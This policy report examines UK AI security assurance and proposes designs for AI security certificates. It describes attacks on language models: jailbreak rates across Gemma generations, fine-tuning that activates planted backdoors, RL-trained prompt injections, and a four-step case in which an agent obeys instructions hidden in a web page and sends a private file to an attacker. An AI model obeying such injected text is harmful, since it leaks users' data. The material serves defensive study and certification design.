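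More than 12,000 people work in AI assurance in the UK, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by techUK, a trade association for technology companies. AI assurance is the British term for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and telling others the result. The association still reports a shortage of people who combine technical, legal, ethical and industry knowledge. There is also no agreed list of the skills they need and no professional body to uphold standards. *Going pro* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, likewise describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

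The figure of 12,000 includes people who check fairness or write company policies, so it is a poor measure of how many could design an adaptive attack. Some people with that skill have ties to AI developers. Several members of the team that broke twelve published defences in 2025 worked for developers, and three members of Gekker's team worked for a firm that sells audits to them. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few assessors. A scheme could instead require assessors to disclose their clients and bar them from assessing a recent employer's systems.

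### What developers let an assessor see

A skilled assessor also needs access to the system. According to ICAEW, the UK government's list of what assessors need includes the system's intended use, its inputs and outputs, the model's algorithm and parameters, and records of how the company oversees and changes the system. Each kind of access allows different security checks, but developers have reasonable grounds for refusing most kinds of access.

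| Access | What the assessor can check | Why the developer may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Attacks that any customer could try | The testing may break its terms of service |
| Details of the defences | Adaptive attacks | The details could reach real attackers |
| The model's weights | White-box attacks and some signs of a backdoor | A thief could copy the whole model |
| Records of training data | Where the data came from and who could have altered it | Trade secrets, copyright claims and personal data |
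| Logs | Attacks on customers, and changes to the model | Customers' private messages |

The government suggested standards for transparency, guidelines on sharing information and technical tools for giving auditors access. One such tool might let an assessor test a model inside the developer's data centre without copying its weights. This would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer could record the assessor's secret attacks and train the next model to resist them.

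Often the supplier doesn't have the information either. A small company that builds an e-mail assistant on another firm's hosted model has never seen the weights or the training data. Its assessor would also need the model developer's permission, which the developer has little reason to give for one small customer.

Even governments have to negotiate with developers for access to AI models. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the government had worked with the developers and the United States to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). By then, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists and is part of the state, so it relies on developers for models but not for income. A commercial testing laboratory has much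 less to offer developers in return for access.

### Britain's plan for a market in assessors

The UK has tried to deal with these problems by improving the market for assessment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out its plan in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), which covers AI assurance in general, including fairness and reliability as well as security. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors make up a fairly small part of that market.

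DSIT expects the market to grow nearly nineteenfold, to more than £18.8 billion by 2035, if the barriers to adopting AI come down. Such forecasts are very uncertain. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, a 2026 announcement from the professional body for computing, repeats the government's figure but also quotes a techUK director who expects sixfold growth.

#### The problems and the options

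Tech Monitor lists four problems that the roadmap is meant to solve. Customers can't tell how good an assessor is, assessors may lack the necessary skills, assessors can't get enough information about the systems, and too few people are developing new methods. The first is the same problem that buyers have with AI products. For example, a hospital that hires an assessor because it can't judge a product's quality can't judge the assessor's quality either.

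For the problem of quality, the government considered three options, which ICAEW describes in detail.

| Option | Who or what gets approval | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual assessor | Customers can see who is qualified, and assessors get a career path | Suitable qualifications barely exist, and AI changes quickly |
| Process certification | One method, such as performance testing | It could quickly make assessments more consistent | It is costly for small firms, and a fixed method may go out of date |
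| Accreditation | The assessment firm | The national accreditation body, UKAS, checks its competence and impartiality | There are few technical standards to accredit firms against |

The government chose to start with the assessors' profession. It thought it might be too early for a regulated body that registers assessors, so it planned to bring together a consortium to prepare for one. This order makes some sense, because experts can start describing the skills an assessor needs straight away, but UKAS can't check whether a firm applies a standard test correctly until people agree on the test.

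But making assessment a profession would address assessors' competence much more directly than their incentives. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and certificates, yet 29% of their readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. A code of ethics may help, particularly if a professional body can expel members who break it. ICAEW's head of technology policy welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence as well as competence, but none of the three options would change who chooses or pays the assessor.

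#### The money

The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes the fund's purpose as supporting research, pilot projects and prototypes, mainly for highly capable AI systems.

In January 2026 the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for Britain's measurement standards. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls the centre a central pillar of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* also reports that it is part of the £11 million. If the centre's whole budget comes from the fund, only £500,000 is left for other recipients.

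Concentrating the money could still be a good decision. The lack of an agreed way to measure resistance to attack holds back all three options, and a national measurement institute has no stake in whether a particular product passes. But the £10.5 million has to cover measurement for AI assurance in general, not just security.

#### The consortium

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 for an initial period of one year. BCS leads the consortium, and its core group also includes UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The group's main tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different assessors need, and map the information assessors require from clients. According to techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group,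 this work could lead to professional certification, probably starting with AI auditors.

Several members of the consortium have an interest in the outcome. BSI sells certification, and BCS could gain members and fees from a new profession. techUK represents both companies that would be assessed and some of the assessors. Their knowledge is hard to replace, but they may agree more easily on training courses than on a rule that stops suppliers choosing their own assessors. Mapping information needs may be the most useful task, since a hospital could copy the resulting list into its contracts, but the consortium itself cannot make a developer hand anything over.

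#### The new government

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, about six weeks after the launch, and merged DSIT into a larger department for business, innovation, science and trade, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Kanishka Narayan, who had welcomed the consortium in June and so already knew its work, stayed on as AI minister with a higher rank.

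Narayan's October statement to Parliament set out the new government's plans without mentioning the roadmap or the consortium. He instead emphasised the state's own expertise, arguing that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. He also promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify claims about how companies develop and run AI systems. Hardware checks might one day confirm that a supplier is running the version of the model that a laboratory tested.

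In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early laws against child labour in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The inspectors worked for the state, so no mill owner could choose a more lenient one. Narayan said that the AI Security Institute would take a significant role in shaping technical standards. But the institute tests the most advanced models, and the supplier of a hospital's e-mail assistant would still hire its own assessor.

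## What could a credible AI security certificate look like now?

Even an honest and skilled laboratory can vouch only for the system it tested. Suppliers keep updating AI products, customers connect them to new tools, and attackers find new methods. A credible certificate therefore needs a rule for when readers should stop relying on it.

### How a test result goes out of date

A supplier may replace a model with a newer one that is easier to attack. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models with the same automated jailbreak search. The attack success rate was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, which is too few for statistical significance, and a small language model judged the answers. But every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate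 than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

Mitra also tried the attacks developed for each generation on the others. Attacks developed for other generations worked on Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A laboratory that tests a new version with old attacks could therefore report a large improvement even if the new version is weaker.

Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. In *All-in-One* (2026), researchers planted dormant attacks in a small Llama model and then fine-tuned it on harmless text. They hadn't designed the attacks to react to fine-tuning, but after 100 training steps on the WikiText dataset, one of them succeeded 93% of the time. When the fine-tuning data was programming exercises, the success rate was 14% after 200 steps and zero after 400. The researchers don't yet know which data will activate such an attack.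 A hospital that fine-tunes a certified model on its own letters therefore needs a new test, although this particular danger arises only if somebody has already tampered with the model.

An agent's vulnerability to attack also depends on its task. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, but in about half of runs for some tasks, such as technical writing and organising files. An agent that passes a test on one kind of task may do much worse on another.

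A new attack can make a test result out of date even if the product hasn't changed. *Learning to Inject* (2026) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train an AI system to write prompt injections. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, the new attack succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the best ready-made attack. The agent also completed more of the user's real tasks under the new attack (65% compared with 34%), so a user would have had less reason to suspect anything.

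### Secure parts in an insecure combination

Connecting one more tool can create a weakness that neither the agent's existing tools nor the new one had alone. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, describe a case from Snyk Labs, in which an agent could use one tool to fetch web pages and another to convert files into plain text:

1. An attacker hides instructions in a web page.
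2. The agent fetches the page with the web tool and reads the instructions.
3. It obeys them and opens a private file with the file tool.
4. It uses the web tool again to send the contents to the attacker.

Both tools worked as their makers intended. A laboratory that tested each tool separately would have missed the problem, because the web tool had no access to private files and the file tool had no way to send them out. The system needed a rule that text from the internet must not cause the agent to open a private file and send it elsewhere, but Zheng and colleagues point out that no single component is responsible for enforcing such a rule.

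They then checked five protocols, the published rules agents use to communicate with tools and each other. They translated the rules into a formal model and had a computer search it for unsafe sequences of actions. The search found 35 weaknesses in individual protocols and another 30 that appeared only when protocols were combined. Some of these are missing precautions rather than breaches of a protocol's rules, and the counts don't measure how often attackers could exploit them.

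A laboratory can't test every combination of tools. If a supplier offers 20 optional tools, there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets. It also can't yet rely on a proof that secure parts will stay secure together, because finding one is an open theoretical problem, according to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026). For now, a certificate has to list the exact set of tools that the laboratory tested together.

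### The patching dilemma

When a certificate is tied strictly to one version of a product, fixing a flaw leaves the repaired version uncertified while the flawed one stays certified. This happens with cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and protects the keys. US federal agencies have to use modules validated under a standard called FIPS 140, and a vendor's repaired module doesn't inherit the old version's validation.

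LinuxSecurity wrote that federal users of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, therefore had to either keep running the flawed software or break the rules by patching it. In 2016, Aas described a similar conflict in *HSM FIPS validation and critical vulnerabilities*, this time for the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Their rules appeared to require both validated firmware and prompt repair of critical flaws, which is impossible if the repair comes only in an unvalidated version.

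In *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), NIST advises patching first and then having the new version validated quickly. A fast procedure for this arrived in May 2018, after two years of work, according to Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018). atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020) explains that NIST waives its fee if the flaw is in the public CVE catalogue, and that the certificate keeps its original expiry date. If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts change, the vendor has to start again.

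The fast procedure may not have changed vendors' habits much. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* found no recorded public update for 324 (78%) of the 415 modules validated under the current version of the standard. Some of these may have needed no repair, and vendors may have shipped patches without seeking validation. But vendors have a reason to leave old code alone if changing it means another round of testing.

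This problem would be harder for AI suppliers. A threshold like 30% makes little sense for a learned model, because retraining can change every parameter slightly. Many AI weaknesses also never get a CVE number. An AI certificate should therefore let the supplier install an urgent fix immediately, show publicly that the new version is awaiting a test, and set a deadline for that test.

### Ways to keep a certificate current

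A short expiry date is the simplest remedy. NIST gives some cryptographic modules an "interim validation", which expires sooner because NIST has only checked that the laboratory's report is complete. An AI scheme could likewise give a shorter certificate to a product that had a lighter test. However, even a three-month certificate would span about 13 versions of a product that is updated weekly. *White paper* (2026), on using civilian research in defence, warns that certifying a system from scratch after every patch can't keep up with weekly updates. It recommends tools that add a dated record of the evidence with each update.

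A scheme can also specify which changes require a new test. Aviation does this for the tools used to develop aircraft software. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), an approval lapses after such a change unless the applicant shows that it still holds. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI, under which assessors review evidence on a set date or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first.

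Small updates may not need the full test. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) suggests that a supplier declare in advance which decisions an update is meant to change, then run the new version alongside the old one and count the changes elsewhere. For example, if an update meant to affect only German invoices also changes 40 of 10,000 decisions about English invoices, 0.4% of the decisions outside the declared area have changed. This figure counts all changes, including improvements, but it would help a laboratory decide what to re-test. However, everyday traffic contains few attacks, so an update could score zero and still make the product easier to hijack.

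Continuous monitoring can catch changes that the supplier didn't announce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest automated checks for whatever changes daily, a review after each major release or incident, and a yearly or half-yearly examination of how the company is run. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) proposes certifying that a product is enrolled in constant testing by an AI attacker. That claim would stay true longer than one day's test result, but an enrolled product could still fail every week, so buyers would need to see the latest results.

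The issuer can withdraw a certificate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) lists four reasons for doing so: a serious incident, faulty evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, and stricter rules from the regulator. It proposes recording each withdrawal in a public log. Buyers need the log because a saved copy of a withdrawn certificate looks like a valid one.

A credible scheme needs all four measures because each deals with a different problem. Re-test rules cover the changes a supplier declares, and monitoring can catch some of the changes it hides. Neither reveals that somebody has invented a better attack. Nobody can predict when that will happen, so a short expiry date is the practical way to make sure testers regularly try new attacks.

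### Five possible designs

| Design | What it promises | Cost | How a supplier could game it | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline certificate | Ordinary security controls and procedures were in place | Usually the lowest of the four assessed designs | Keep good records for a weak product | Certification companies and some large buyers |
| Scoped attack test | One version resisted a stated effort to the stated extent | Skilled testers' time, again at every renewal | Choose a weak attacker, or train against the expected attacks | Red-teaming firms and many security researchers |
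| Graded levels | Auditors looked to a stated depth | From hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million a year | Advertise the level as a grade of security | Researchers and firms that want a market in AI audits |
| Assurance case | A regulator accepted the argument for a particular use | High for both the supplier and the regulator | Leave out awkward evidence | Safety engineers |
| Published results only | Numbers without a verdict | Low if the tests already exist | Publish only the good results | Researchers and buyers with their own experts |

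A baseline certificate is the easiest to introduce, because auditors already know how to check passwords, access rights and incident plans. It is worth having, since many attackers will use ordinary hacking. But a broad scheme can contain very little about security. *AI Assessment in Practice* presents a scheme for trustworthy AI that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with a certification company. Only 5 of the scheme's 139 objectives concern cybersecurity, while 62 concern human oversight.

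AIUC-1, which a start-up launched in 2025, combines a baseline with attack tests for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls, a yearly audit and quarterly technical tests. One control requires outside experts to check whether an agent can misuse its tools, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Resilient Cyber, whose author has joined the consortium behind AIUC-1, lists JP Morgan and Salesforce among the consortium's members. BSI audits the procedures, as its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains.

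In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser finds the tests useful but identifies several things that could weaken them. The scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent and which tools the audit covers. The supplier also chooses its auditor. The start-up behind AIUC-1 writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified companies. Its founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That gives them a real incentive to be careful, but only about insured losses, and a young company may care more about signing up customers than about avoiding later claims.

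An attack test with a defined scope gives a buyer the most direct evidence about prompt injection. The certificate should state the testers' hours, access and skill as well as their success rate. This fits the aim Vassilev set out when NIST announced his proof on guardrails, which was to reach a point where finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted also saw good value in red-teaming specifications matched to particular kinds of attacker. However, suppliers will prefer a specification that assumes a weak attacker, so someone else has to write it.

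A certificate with graded levels shows readers how thorough the assessment was. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of safety and security at leading AI companies. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of testing, with much reliance on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months of work, with internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more |
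| 3 | Several years of oversight, with full access to the models | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Constant checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The main danger is that buyers will take a high level to mean high security, as they could with the Common Criteria levels. A high level means the auditor is very confident in its conclusion, which could be that a company's protection is poor. The authors have varied interests, and two work for the company behind AIUC-1.

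An assurance case is better suited to a dangerous or unusual product. The supplier might claim that an e-mail from a stranger cannot make the system send money to a new account, explain why, and attach test results and code as evidence. A regulator can then examine the system's own permissions and surroundings, which a standard test may ignore. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends dating the evidence and comparing each new version with the last. But the regulator needs experts who can spot what a well-written argument leaves out, and using them on every chatbot would be wasteful.

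Publishing results without a certificate avoids a misleading badge, but leaves buyers to interpret the figures. *INFUSE* reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% or 15.4% for the same runs, depending on how they are judged. A bank's security team can find out why the figures differ, but a small clinic probably can't.

For an ordinary product, the best choice now is a baseline certificate and a scoped attack test, with the results reported separately. A combined score would let a supplier make up for a poor attack test with good paperwork. Graded audits make more sense for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, because customers can't see how well those companies protect their models.

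### The danger of false confidence

Some critics object that any certificate will make people careless. A hospital that sees the word "certified" may connect its assistant to patient records without asking what the laboratory tested. This fear is reasonable, given the record of website trust seals and of the Windows 2000 certificate.

The usual reply is that, without certificates, buyers rely on the seller's claims rather than becoming careful experts. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and that publishing everything can't replace outside review because some security details have to stay confidential. A hospital, for example, would learn more from a narrow test by an outsider than from a brochure that promises "bank-grade security".

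This reply holds only if good products are more likely than bad ones to have the certificate, which is Edelman's condition for website seals. Even then, the certificate can mislead people if the supplier advertises it as proof of security. The issuer can reduce that risk by putting the attack success rate and the main exclusions on the front page and forbidding suppliers to advertise the certificate without them.

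Before a scheme starts, researchers could also show buyers different versions of a certificate and ask them which attacks they think it covers. If most buyers of an e-mail assistant believe a certificate for staff training covers prompt injection, the issuer should change the wording or drop the certificate.

### Illustration: an agent that reads e-mail and pays invoices

The following scheme is fictional, and its numbers are only examples. A company sells hospitals an agent that reads suppliers' e-mails, compares the attached invoices with the hospital's orders and pays the invoices.

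#### Scope and limits

The certificate names the version of the agent, the language model it uses and the three systems it connects to: the mailbox, the order database and the bank. The agent can't send e-mail or browse the web. If a customer adds another tool, the certificate no longer covers that customer's agent.

Ordinary software between the model and the bank enforces these limits:

- The agent can pay only accounts on an approved list, which it can't edit.
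- Each payment must match an open order.
- A person must approve any payment above $2,000, and any payment that would take the day's total of unapproved payments above $10,000.
- Staff confirm new bank details by phoning a number already on file, not one from the e-mail.
- The software writes the invoice number in the payment reference, so that the agent can't use this field to leak a patient's name.

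*R-BED* likewise recommends enforcing limits on authority outside the model. Even if an attacker controls everything the model does, the hospital can lose at most $10,000 a day without somebody's approval, or $30,000 between reviews if staff check the payments every three days. The money would go to known suppliers, so the hospital could probably recover much of it. The attacker would profit only by controlling a supplier's account.

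#### Tests and report

The laboratory first tests the limits by bypassing the model and sending 500 forbidden payment orders straight to the software that guards the bank connection. The product fails if any order gets through. New prompt injections won't make this result outdated, because the test already assumes the attacker controls the model.

Four skilled testers then spend ten working days attacking the complete system by e-mail. They know the defences and can put instructions in messages and invoices, but they don't have the model's parameters. The product passes if no money reaches an unapproved account and at most 2% of attempts cause a wrong payment to an approved one.

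In this example, none of 1,000 attempts sends money to an unapproved account, but 9 cause a wrong payment to an approved supplier, the first after 14 hours of work. The report's front page gives these figures, the $10,000 limit and the main exclusions, such as a dishonest employee or a hacked supplier. Because so few attempts succeed, the true success rate could be nearly twice the measured 0.9%, and a new attack could raise it further.

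If a tester costs $2,000 a day, each attack test costs $80,000, and two a year cost $160,000. A supplier with 400 customers could recover that by charging each $400 a year, while one with ten customers would have to charge each $16,000. A scheme this strict could therefore drive small suppliers out of the market unless they share tests or receive public help.

#### Expiry and re-tests

| Event | What happens |
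|---|---|
| Six months pass | The certificate expires unless the product passes a test with new attacks |
| The supplier changes or fine-tunes the model | The new version has no certificate until it passes the attack test |
| The supplier adds a tool or data source | The laboratory tests the whole combination again |
| The supplier changes the payment software | The laboratory repeats the test of the limits |
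| Researchers publish a relevant new attack | The laboratory tries it within ten working days |
| The supplier installs an urgent security fix | The public register shows "patched, test pending" for up to 30 days |
| Money reaches an unapproved account | The issuer suspends the certificate the same day |

The supplier uses another company's model and may not know when that model changes. The laboratory therefore sends the model the same secret questions every night and looks for unusual differences in the answers. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check that the model in use is the one the auditors examined. Such a check could miss a small change, so the supplier's contract with the model developer should also require notice of changes.

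#### The government's role

The government pays for the test method, keeps a changing collection of unpublished attacks, and accredits the laboratories. It doesn't issue the certificate itself, because it would need a huge staff to test every commercial agent. It also assigns a laboratory to each supplier, pays the laboratory from a common fund, and re-checks some of its work, so that suppliers can't shop for an easy test. A public register shows which certificates are valid, suspended or awaiting a test. Public hospitals buy only agents on the register, which gives suppliers a reason to join.

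A public authority also has to decide how much an agent may spend without a person's approval. A single hospital might accept the risk of losing $10,000 a day. But if 400 hospitals use the same agent, one new attack could work on all of them at once and misdirect up to $4 million a day. Neither the supplier nor any one hospital has much reason to plan for that combined loss.
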